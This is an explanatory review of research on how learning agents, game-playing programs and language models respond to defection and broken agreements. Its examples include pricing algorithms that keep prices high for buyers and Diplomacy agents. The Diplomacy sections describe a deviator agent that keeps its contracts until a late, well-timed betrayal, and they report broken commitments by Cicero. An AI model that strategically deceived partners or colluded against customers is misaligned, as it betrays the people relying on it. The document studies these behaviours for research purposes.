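The defecting policy maximises the agent's own value minus a share of the partner's, so the agent may give up some of its own reward to lower the partner's. This makes the policy a sanction as well as a withdrawal of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has no separate move for sanctioning, sanctioning looks the same as withholding cooperation.

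Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a selfish learner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that always used the cooperative policy averaged 0.7 points, while the selfish learner averaged 3.7. When the agent could switch between its two policies, the pair's combined score rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 when two selfish learners played each other. The result was the same whether the agent learned the two policies in advance or during play.

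By the end of training, the agent spent nearly all its time in the cooperative policy. Someone who watched only those last games could easily mistake it for an unconditional cooperator, although the selfish partner had learned to cooperate with an agent that retaliates. A forced defection large enough to pass the threshold would show that the agent still retaliates.

Switching helped less in a game called CleanUp-Lite, where apples grow only if somebody clears dirt from a river and clearing dirt earns nothing. Each player can also zap the other, which disables it for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two purely cooperative agents played each other. Its selfish partner cleaned somewhat more, but their combined reward was 16, compared with 18 when a purely cooperative agent played the same kind of partner. With five runs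 and wide margins of error, that difference may be due to chance. Morri and colleagues think retaliation is less useful when the main problem is dividing up the work, which seems plausible because a zapped partner can't clean.

### Traders that take back their offer

None of this shows whether learners would develop such a response without a designer. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) reports a forced-defection test on agents that had learned to trade on their own.

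Four agents with separate neural networks gather fruit and greens, which grow on opposite sides of a grid. An agent earns 1 point for each step in which it eats both foods and 0.1 if it eats one. A heavy penalty for standing in the dark leads the agents to a campfire at night. The game has no trading mechanism, so agents can only move, pick food up and put it down half a unit at a time.

The agents waited for morning for about the first 55,000 rounds of training, then began to leave food for each other. In four of the five trials they settled into two pairs that traded in a regular way. The partners stood a cell apart, and each put down half a unit of food. They then swapped places, and each picked up what the other had left. Meeting on one cell would have been simpler, so Garbus and Pollack suspected that the distance gave each trader time to react if its partner cheated.

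To test this, they took control of one agent in the middle of a trade and made it cheat in one of two ways. In the first, it put food down, waited for its partner to do the same, and then picked its food back up before going after the partner's. In the second, it offered nothing and went straight for the partner's food. They did this with every agent in all four trials, and every time the partner took its food back, returning to its original cell if necessary, and the cheating agent got nothing.

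The consistency surprised Garbus and Pollack because the agents had so little to lose. An agent loses about 0.5 points when it loses half a unit of food, and gains about 4.5 from a completed trade. The researchers suggest that the agents defend their food firmly because a partner who can't take it for free has to offer something in return. The agents also had some opportunity to learn this during training. Their moves were partly random, so they occasionally dropped food that others could take, and over thousands of rounds they would have met partners who gave nothing back.

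In prisoner's dilemma terms, these agents have zero forgiveness. But taking back an offer leaves the defecting partner no worse off than before the trade, so it is closer to withdrawing from one exchange than to retaliating.

The agents were much worse at dealing with outsiders. When Garbus and Pollack steered an agent from one pair towards the other pair's trade, it stole food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief. Others refused to start a trade while it stood next to them, or stopped trading after the first theft. A pair might also guard against one outsider and ignore another. Each pair seems to have formed habits against the particular agents it had had trouble with, rather than a general response to cheating. Trading itself was also partly a habit tied to particular partners. When the researchers kept the usual partners away from the fire, some of the remaining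 agents traded with each other nearly as much as normal, and others didn't trade at all.

In the fifth trial, three agents had to share a food supply that suited only one pair of traders. One of them regularly left some greens for the odd one out, which collected them while the other two traded. When Garbus and Pollack stopped the first agent from leaving the greens, the agent that usually received them got in the way of the trade and took some of the fruit on offer. A simple preference for the nearest available food would produce much the same behaviour, so the obstruction was not necessarily a sanction for breaking a custom.

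### Price wars between pricing programs

Economists have run forced-defection tests on far more learners, in simulated markets. Two programs sell competing products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. For the sellers, charging a high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection, although cooperation makes customers pay more. Each program uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from every possible price in every situation. In the standard version there are 15 prices, and a situation consists of the two prices charged in the previous round, so the table covers 225 situations.

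In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs trained by reinforcement learning settle on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and over the next few periods both programs raised their prices back up. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, which would make the high prices a form of collusion.

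Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of programs after switching off their learning, and found the same basic pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, on average from about 1.78 to 1.47, the competitive price in this market. In 98% of pairs, both programs then returned to their old prices, after about five periods on average. In 92% of pairs, a program that undercut once and then resumed its usual behaviour lost more profit than it gained.

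They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits the rival. The rival responded in almost the same way, cutting its price to about 1.51 in 960 pairs before both returned to normal. A person who treated generosity and cheating alike would seem not to have understood the arrangement. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already reported that price rises also set off price wars.

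Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute this to the programs' fixed tables. A given pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 89% of the program pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same prices, so those pairs would have returned to their old prices after any disturbance. Some of this comes from the set-up alone, because even pairs with random tables returned to where they started 70% of the time, though they took almost three times as long.

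The tables are unreliable away from the usual prices for the same reason that q hardly changes in a gradient learner whose partner never defects. The programs experiment less and less as training goes on, so they rarely visit most of the 225 situations, and the entries for those situations reflect a few early samples or none. As a result, the programs behave in two ways that programs with a real punishment rule should not. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the programs' prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. In addition, 77% of the programs undercut a scripted partner within four periods, although that partner would have kept its price high until they undercut it and then punished them forever.

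The punishment also deters less than it seems to. A program with access to its rival's table could have raised its profit by 17.5% on average by planning several moves ahead. The programs missed this gain because they stopped experimenting before they found it. In five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the possible gain was still 10.4%.

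Some of these objections have answers. Calvano and colleagues argued in a later paper that the collusion is genuine, partly because it depends on how much weight the programs give future profits, as it should if the threat of punishment sustains it. In the original experiment, a small forced price cut led both programs to drop their prices below the cut before recovering, which would be odd if the system were just returning to its usual price. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can include punishment for raising prices, since a rule that protects an established price may react to any departure from it.

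The overshooting is weaker evidence than it looks, because a table can produce almost any prices on the way back. The reply about equilibrium is stronger, but it supports only the claim that such a rule is possible, and the tests with new partners suggest that most of these programs don't have one. It seems fair to say that they retaliate in kind, since they answer a price cut with a price cut and this usually costs the cheat money. The evidence that they learned to do so because it deters cheating is much weaker.

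The result may be particular to this market. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds the structure of a punishment scheme under only some ways of timing and observing price changes. In simpler markets, the learned rule is easier to interpret. The learner in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) converges on charging the monopoly price after mutual cooperation and punishing a deviation for one period. The most successful programs in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) learn win-stay-lose-shift.

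The result of a forced-defection test can depend heavily on what the partner does afterwards, as win-stay-lose-shift shows. Suppose the partner defects in round 5 of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. The player does badly, so it switches to defection in round 6. If a script makes the partner cooperate from round 6 on, the player earns 5 points that round and so keeps defecting to the end, just as grim would. If the partner also plays win-stay-lose-shift and the experimenter releases it after round 5, the partner repeats its profitable defection in round 6. Both then score 1 point, so both return to cooperation in round 7. The pricing experiments release the partner after one period, so a rule can look forgiving in them even if it would look unforgiving against a scripted cooperator.

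### Leaving and punishing

The traders and the pricing programs had few ways to respond, but learners in some other studies can choose whom to play with. Morri and colleagues describe two such studies, by Anastassacos and colleagues (2020) and Leung and colleagues (2026). In the first, agents see potential partners' recent actions before choosing one to play a prisoner's dilemma with. In the second, agents rely mainly on their own experience and get limited information about games between others. According to Morri and colleagues, agents in both studies learn to favour cooperative partners and to avoid defectors or retaliate against them, a strategy similar to tit-for-tat.

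Withdrawing helps a learner more here than in the agreement model of Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, because a learner that leaves a defector can find a better partner. Leaving also changes what the other agents learn, since a defector whom nobody picks has a reason to start cooperating.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, point out a weakness in the 2020 study. An agent's reputation there was only its most recent action, so an agent could cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit it, a possibility the study did not explore. They also cite work in which Q-learning agents failed to cooperate even when they could see each other's reputations, which suggests that information about defectors is of little use to learners without some further mechanism.

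Dasgupta and Musolesi studied populations of learners that could punish. In direct punishment, an agent lowers its own partner's payoff, and in third-party punishment, it lowers the payoff of an agent that was playing with someone else. Direct punishment promoted cooperation, and worked better when agents could also choose partners and see reputations. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most cooperation in the shortest time.

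However, populations that used only direct punishment earned significantly more in total, even though they cooperated less. Punishment lowers the rewards of both the punisher and the punished, so a population can cooperate a great deal and still lose much of what it gains. Competition for partners can also give agents a reason to punish cooperators, because punishment makes a rival look worse. Dasgupta and Musolesi examined this kind of unjust punishment as well.

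Their main result on direct punishment depends on agents receiving a net reward for punishing a defector. In everyday use, "sanctioning" suggests that someone accepts a loss to uphold a rule, but these agents may punish only for the reward. To test whether they would also punish at a loss, an experimenter could remove the reward after training and then force a defection. A few punishments would prove little, since a trained habit can persist for a while even if the agent is still learning, and will not fade once learning has stopped.

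### Commitment or indifference

A single forced defection can distinguish a learner that reciprocates from one that is indifferent to its partner. In the Coin Game, Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent and their unconditional cooperator both earned 69 points with a cooperative partner. The difference showed as soon as the partner was selfish, because the cooperator still left the partner's coins alone and its score fell to −56.

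The unconditional cooperator behaves exactly like someone who had promised to cooperate whatever happened. Its policy takes the positions of the players and coins as input and keeps no record of the partner's past actions. No measurement in the Coin Game could distinguish this behavior from loyalty, because neither player had promised anything.

Testing whether an agreement changes how the agents respond to defection would therefore require adding to the game. A programmer could add an opening move that doesn't affect the payoffs, count a deal as made if both agents choose it, and compare their responses to a forced defection with and without a deal. None of these studies did this. Selfish learners might ignore the opening move unless it came to predict what their partner would do.

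Accidental defections would be easy to test in software, but the designed agents would probably do badly. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent tolerates bad luck that follows a cooperative action, but it has no way to tolerate an accidental defection. Their outcome-based agent tolerates neither, and Reciprocal Q-Augmentation tolerates an accidental defection only if it is small enough to stay under the threshold. The pricing programs have come closest to being tested this way, and they started a price war after a move that benefited a rival.

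We learn little about the designed learners from whether they resume cooperation, because their designers decided that they would. Two of them resume on a timer, before the partner has shown any improvement, which tit-for-tat never does. Nobody programmed Garbus and Pollack's traders to resume or not, so whether they would is an open question. An experimenter could test this by making one trader cheat on the first night and deal honestly on the second, then checking whether its partner still puts food down.

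## Agents that make agreements and meet a partner who breaks them

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to capture a majority of the supply centres. The players negotiate in private before every turn, then all move at once. The rules don't oblige anyone to keep a deal. An attack often succeeds only if another player's units support it, so players need allies, but each wants to win.

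The players in the Coin Game and the pricing markets could defect, but they had no agreements to break. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) compares three responses to a broken agreement: carrying on as before, refusing further deals with the offender, and trying to lower the offender's chance of winning. Refusing to deal with the offender and punishing it are separate actions in Diplomacy, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

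Kramár and colleagues started with programs that could play the game but not negotiate. Each had one neural network that suggested moves and another that estimated every player's chance of winning from a given position. Both networks had learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers left the networks unchanged and added procedures for making contracts and for reacting to a broken one.

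### Two ways to make a contract

A contract restricts what two players may do on the next turn and then expires. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is peace. Neither may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both players offer it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once. A program simulates the next turn many times with and without the contract, and offers peace if the contract improves its own estimated chance of winning.

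The Propose-Choose protocol allows more detailed contracts, which fix the move of every unit the two players own. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others, then chooses one of the contracts it has made or received. A contract takes effect only if both players choose it, so a greedy proposal will probably fail.

The programs therefore look for contracts with a high Nash bargaining score, which is the product of the two players' gains over what each could expect without the contract. A contract that adds 4 percentage points to each player's chance of winning scores 16. One that adds 7 points for one player and 1 for the other scores 7, although the total gain is the same.

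When no program could break a contract, programs that negotiated won more often than those that did not. They won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal.

### What a breach gains, and what each response costs the offender

Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and let five kinds of agent play each other in various combinations.

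| Agent | What it does with its own contracts | What it does after a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them all | Carries on, and goes on making contracts with the offender |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them all | Makes no more contracts with the offender for the rest of the game |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them all | Tries to lower the offender's chance of winning for the rest of the game |
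| Simple Deviator | Moves as if it had made none | Carries on |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks them whenever it expects to gain | Carries on |

The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract. It compares the best move it can find that the contract allows with the best move it can find overall, and breaks the contract if the unrestricted move looks better. Against Baseline Negotiators, which continue to trust a partner who breaks deals, it won two to three times as often as they did. Even the Simple Deviator, which acts as if it had made no contract but doesn't try to exploit anyone, clearly beat them.

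Binary Negotiators did much better, either winning more often than the Conditional Deviators or greatly reducing the deviators' lead, depending on how many of each were playing. When only a few players refused to deal with offenders, the deviators could still win more often, presumably because they had many other partners to cheat.

Sanctioning worked even better. Once a partner breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent switches from maximising its own chance of winning to maximising that chance minus α times the offender's, where α is the weight it gives to lowering the offender's chance. The experiments used α = 1.

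For example, an agent might have to choose between an ordinary move and a hostile one. The ordinary move would leave it with a 20% chance of winning and the offender with 25%, while the hostile move would leave it with 18% and the offender with 15%. A Baseline Negotiator would make the ordinary move. With α = 1, a Sanctioning Agent would score the ordinary move 20 − 25 = −5 and the hostile move 18 − 15 = 3, so it would give up 2 percentage points to lower the offender's chance by 10. It would choose the hostile move for any α above 0.2.

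When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators lost their advantage and won much less often than the sanctioners. The Sanctioning Agents played exactly like Baseline Negotiators when they had no one to sanction, so they kept the benefits of negotiating.

### Retaliating without breaking one's word

Sanctioning Agents never break a contract themselves, so they can retaliate and still keep their commitments. An agent's attacks on a former partner don't mean its promises are worthless, because its contracts with everyone else still bind it. If it is at peace with Austria, for example, it may not march into an Austrian province even when that is the best route to the offender.

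This combination is easier here because the contracts are short. Both parties move at the same time, so an agent discovers a breach only after it has done its own part. By then the contract has expired, and the agent has no promise to the offender left to keep or break. In the earlier example of a deal to cooperate for ten rounds, the injured player reaches round 6 with five rounds of its promise still to run. Kramár and colleagues' experiment can't show what a Sanctioning Agent should do in that position.

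The agents' reactions are also crude. Binary Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents only check whether the contract allowed their partner's move, so they would treat a Simple Deviator, which has forgotten the deal, like a Conditional Deviator, which planned to cheat. They never forgive an offender, which can't apologise or offer compensation and whose later good behaviour makes no difference, much as with the revenge strategy in the evolutionary model of broken agreements. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes the Sanctioning Agent as an opponent with a grudge, which fits its behaviour, though the "grudge" is one extra term in a formula.

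The agents' networks had learned how to play Diplomacy, but the researchers wrote the rules for withdrawing and sanctioning and chose α. The results are good evidence that sanctioning deters breaches in this game, but they don't show whether an agent would learn to sanction on its own.

### A deviator that waits for its moment

A Conditional Deviator is a poor test of sanctioning because it breaks contracts for the smallest expected gain, which turns other players against it early. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed the Learned Deviator, a more patient opponent. It behaves like a Baseline Negotiator until two conditions hold at the same time, then becomes a Conditional Deviator.

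One condition is that breaking a contract would bring a large enough immediate gain. The other is that the agent has little to fear from retaliation, either because all its contract partners are weak or because one partner is so strong that the two of them hold nearly all the chances of winning, in which case that partner has strong reason to attack anyway. "Learned" here means that the researchers tried many combinations of the two thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games with each, and kept the combination that won most.

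With the best thresholds, the agent kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. It broke the rest late in the game, on average at turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose.

The deviator broke contracts only when it was already well placed, yet it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioners under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game had a single winner, a 1.7% advantage would mean that the deviator won about 14.5% of games and each sanctioner about 14.25%. The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but its strong position beforehand makes it hard to tell how much the breach helped.

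Human players sometimes use the same strategy, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end. A known last round creates the same temptation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A Sanctioning Agent can punish an offender only within the current game, so its threat deters less as the game nears its end.

An agent that kept 99.8% of its promises because it valued keeping them would have nearly the same contract record as the Learned Deviator, so the record is not a reliable measure of character. To distinguish the two agents, an experimenter could replace the six sanctioners with Baseline Negotiators and tune the thresholds again. An agent that kept contracts only to avoid retaliation should then break them far more often.

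### Why sanctioning may not last

Kramár and colleagues also asked whether a population of Sanctioning Agents would remain stable if its members could change their behaviour. They found that it was only near an equilibrium. The Learned Deviator's small advantage gives each member a slight incentive to break contracts. If many members do so, sanctioning hurts the agents that do it more, which gives the others a reason to stop sanctioning.

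In the example of the two moves, the sanctioner loses 2 percentage points by making the hostile move and the offender loses 10, so the other five players gain 12 between them without doing anything. Each player would therefore prefer to let someone else do the punishing. Unlike the punishers in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, a Sanctioning Agent gets no net reward for punishing, and it keeps punishing only because its programmers fixed the formula.

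The slow erosion that Bachrach and Kramár describe is avoidable. If the same players met in game after game, a player that betrayed others late in one game would lose its allies in the next. A reputation system could have a similar effect by warning players who had not been cheated themselves. The agents in these experiments started each game afresh and reacted only to breaches of their own contracts.

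### Learning to agree when nobody can cheat

Other researchers have trained agents to decide for themselves which agreements to make. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, introduced the Markov commitment game, in which every turn has three stages. Each agent first proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each agent then either commits to the whole plan or rejects it. Finally, if all the agents committed, the game carries out the plan. Otherwise, every agent chooses its action freely.

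The agents learn all three decisions by adjusting them to increase their own long-run reward. When an agent updates its proposals, it accounts for how a different proposal would change the other agents' decisions to commit. An optional training term discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement.

In Zhu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and its partner loses 3. Ordinary selfish learners soon settled on mutual defection. The agents in the commitment game learned to propose cooperation and commit to it nearly every time, and to defect whenever they had no agreement.

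The payoffs explain which plans the agents learned to accept. Without an agreement, both agents defect and each loses 2 points, so a plan is worth accepting if an agent would lose less than that. The agents accepted mutual cooperation, in which they would lose 1 point. They rejected plans that let the partner exploit them by defecting while they cooperated, in which they would lose 3. But they accepted plans that let them exploit the partner in the same way, in which they would lose nothing.

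Zhu and colleagues present the rejections as robustness against malicious partners, and a partner that always proposes defection does get defection in return. But this partner announces a bad plan and the agent declines it, so no promise is broken. Once everyone has committed to an agreement, the game doesn't allow anyone to break it, so it can't show how the agents would respond to a breach. The part of each agent that acts without an agreement uses only the current state of the game as input. In a one-state game such as the prisoner's dilemma, it could not retaliate for an earlier defection even if retaliating would increase its reward.

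Another of their games shows how much the agents rely on this guarantee. Each player can give way or press its advantage. If only one gives way, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Otherwise, both get nothing. Pressing is the better choice in any single round, so selfish players earn nothing. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns giving way, so each gained 1 point every two rounds.

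The binding plan removes a selfish agent's temptation to break the agreement. Without the plan, the player who gave way first would have to trust the other to return the favour, and the other player would already have its 2 points and could save 1 by refusing.

### Promises between programs and people

*Cooperating with machines* (2018), by Jacob Crandall and colleagues, describes one of the two earlier systems that attracted most attention for keeping or breaking promises to people. Both are now mainly of historical interest. The system was a reinforcement learner that exchanged messages with human partners in repeated games and kept to its own proposals. This is evidence of honesty, but not evidence that it would keep an agreement after its partner had broken it.

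The other system is Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2022. It negotiated in ordinary English, and newspapers described it as skilled at deception. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested that reputation in 24 games, each with two to four people and several copies of Cicero. The people knew some of their opponents were programs. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

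Wongkamjan and colleagues also used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the moves players made. For example, a promise to move a fleet to Sweden counted as broken if the player's final orders didn't include that move.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) |
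| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) |

By this count, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. Yet human players suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions were unreliable. In the messages between humans, where senders had also marked their own lies, players correctly identified only five lies.

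The table is weaker evidence than its exact figures suggest. In a check against a sample of messages, only about half of the broken commitments the software reported were real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. If it misread human messages more often than Cicero's, that alone could explain much of the difference. The software also looked only for specific moves, so it would miss a player who agreed to an alliance and then attacked.

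A sender can break a commitment without having meant to deceive. Cicero first decides on a set of moves and then writes messages that reflect them. If it later changes its plan without telling the other player, an honest message becomes a broken commitment. The count includes these cases along with calculated lies, on the grounds that the other player has relied on the message either way.

The human players told Cicero 273 deliberate lies and told each other 45. Part of the gap arose because they sent Cicero more than twice as many messages, but they also lied to it at a higher rate, in about 5% of messages compared with about 2% of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. If so, they exploited a partner they thought would not retaliate, as the Conditional Deviators exploited the Baseline Negotiators. But the study counted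 lies and breaches and did not measure how Cicero treated a player who had just broken a deal, so the players' expectation may have been wrong.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its promises probably had little to do with its success. In a further 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

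### When a team member may drop a joint plan

The agents described so far treat an agreement as a restriction on each player's moves. Computer scientists had earlier studied what agents need to pursue a goal as a team, and when a member may stop. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) start with two drivers, one leading the other until the follower recognises the road home. Suppose each simply intends to do his part as long as the other does. If the leader realises he doesn't know the way, nothing stops him from speeding off. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on.

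Such an arrangement can fail even if both drivers are considerate and nothing has gone wrong. A driver has a reason to make other plans if he thinks the other might misread an innocent turn, or if he thinks the other might have the same doubt about him. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, use the convoy again to distinguish a team from ordinary traffic, and Tambe (1997) uses it in developing a general model of teamwork for software agents.

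Levesque and colleagues' solution is a precise definition of joint commitment. It uses the idea of mutual belief, which two agents have if both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if three things hold:

- They mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it.
- They mutually believe that both want to achieve it.
- Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone, they go on mutually believing that each either still wants it or has found out that it is achieved or impossible and is trying to let the other know.

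An agent who privately discovers that the goal is impossible may therefore stop working on it but must tell its partner. The partner must not give up merely because it suspects the other agent has. It must keep working until it learns something about the goal itself that justifies stopping, and it can do so because it can count on being told if its work is pointless. A Diplomacy player who quietly abandons a promised move because circumstances have changed violates this duty to tell the other player.

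Under this definition, whether the commitment in the ten-round example survives a defection depends on how the players described their goal. If they committed to cooperating in all ten rounds, a defection in round 5 makes that impossible. Both players can see this, so the commitment ends at once and the injured player is free to do as it likes in round 6. If they instead committed to earning at least 50 points between them, the commitment stands, because they have 29 points after round 5 and can still reach 59. The defection alone does not justify abandoning it. The players could also make the commitment conditional by including the partner's good faith in the reason for it.

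However, the theory barely addresses deliberate breach. Levesque and colleagues describe how faithful partners deal with confusion, and they assume for simplicity that the partners can always communicate eventually. Their definition requires both agents to keep the goal until one of the permitted endings occurs. A partner who drops it earlier for private gain never met that requirement, so by this definition the two were never jointly committed, whatever they said to each other. On Gilbert's account, the commitment remains in force after the breach.

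Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, also question how much mutual belief a team needs. They give examples of what looks like joint behaviour without common belief, the technical equivalent of mutual belief, and propose variants of common belief that can support acting together when the usual kind never arises.

### Hunting as an imagined "we"

*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* (Zhao, 2023) compares people with two kinds of program, one built around a joint goal and one around a shared reward. In the experiment, three hunters chased one, two or four prey on a screen. Each prey was faster than the hunters, so the hunters did best by all chasing the same one at a time.

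The three reward-sharing hunters had trained together by reinforcement learning, and each received the same reward for every catch. They did worse when there were more prey, although they should have done better. Each tended to chase the animal nearest to it, so they often pursued different ones. People maintained their performance with more prey by settling on a single target.

The program built around a joint goal did so too. Each of its hunters models the group as a single agent, "we", that controls all three bodies, and tries to infer which prey that agent is pursuing. The hunter picks a likely target, plans a move for every hunter, makes its own move and observes the others' moves. It then updates its belief about the target and repeats the process.

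For example, suppose a hunter at first thinks two prey, A and B, are equally likely to be the joint target, and each hunter moves towards the target 80% of the time. If two hunters head for A and one for B, the probability of these moves is 0.128 if the target is A (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 0.032 if it is B, so A is now four times as likely as B. After another round of the same moves, A is sixteen times as likely, and the hunter that was chasing B will probably join the others, so that all three agree on a target without exchanging a message.

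Mixed teams of people and these programs hunted about as well as teams of people alone, while replacing people with reward-sharing hunters made a team worse. This is good evidence that sharing a reward isn't enough to make learners stick to a common goal. Another of Zhao's experiments, which penalized movement, supports this. Hunters that shared the reward equally stopped hunting once the penalty was high enough, since each could benefit from the others' efforts. Hunters that got more of the reward the closer they were to the catch kept hunting.

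The main hunting experiment tests whether a team persists with a goal when other prey distract it, not how its members respond to a breach. A reward-sharing hunter that goes after the wrong animal is a bad teammate but not a defector, because all three hunters share every catch and it gains nothing at the others' expense.

The "we" program also cannot recognise a defector, because it treats every move as evidence of the team's target. If one hunter left the others to catch a prey for itself, the program would assign a slightly higher probability to that prey being the team's target. The problem would be worse in a team of two. If one hunter headed for A and the other for B, the calculation above would leave both targets equally likely, so the loyal hunter would have no evidence that its partner had defected.

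People may respond differently to a teammate who won't join in. In one recorded game, two human hunters started out chasing the same prey while a reward-sharing program kept chasing another. Eventually one of the people gave up the joint chase, and all three players ended up chasing different animals. A single game can't show why that person stopped, and they may simply have changed their mind about which prey was easiest to catch.

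## Language models after a defection in repeated games

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it plays a repeated game. Before each move, it receives a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and a record of earlier rounds. Its training data include decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, much of which praises tit-for-tat, so a model that retaliates may just be repeating that advice.

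Because the players make no agreement, such experiments can show how forgiving a model is and what that depends on, but not whether it keeps commitments.

Early studies found little forgiveness. When Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play short repeated games, it answered a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, as the grim strategy does. This can be the most profitable response, as in the earlier ten-round example, where a player whose scripted partner cooperates from round 6 onward earns the most by never cooperating again. Nicoló Fontana and colleagues tested older models against opponents that defected at different rates and found that the models' cooperation varied with that rate.

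### Forgiveness in tournaments

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports the most detailed figures, from seven tournaments. Six began with 24 players, made up of two copies of each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player met every other in a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after each round (10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament), and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The models received this probability and up to 20 earlier moves in the prompt, and had to give a short rationale and a move. After each phase of the tournament, the more successful strategies received more copies.

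The 20 players in the seventh tournament were four copies each of three language models, a player that moved at random, and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. The table shows how often the models cooperated after each of three outcomes of the previous round.

| Tournament | Model | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
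| 10% chance of ending | GPT-4o mini | 99.2% | 15.5% | 8.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| 25% chance of ending | GPT-4o mini | 99.5% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.2% |
| 10%, with a new random player in each phase | GPT-4o mini | 99.3% | 23.4% | 11.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| 10%, mostly language models | GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 16.3% |
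| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 39.7% |

The fourth column shows how the injured player responded in round 6. GPT-4o mini and Gemini usually retaliated, while Claude 3 Haiku usually forgave. Gemini was less forgiving than GPT-4o mini in every tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros call stable differences like this "strategic fingerprints".

The models' forgiveness rates varied much more between tournaments than their ranking did. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often in the last tournament as in the first, although the payoffs and the chance of the game ending were the same. The most likely reason is that the opponents changed. The language models in the last tournament cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, so a typical defection there probably came from a partner that had mostly cooperated. The earlier tournaments included strategies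 that defected regularly. This explanation is hard to check because the published rates combine all opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

Pooled rates also make it hard to tell which opponents the models forgave. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini became more forgiving in the third tournament in the table because it learned to excuse the random player's defections. If so, that was a mistake, because the random player cooperates half the time regardless of what its partner does, so cooperating with it earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3.

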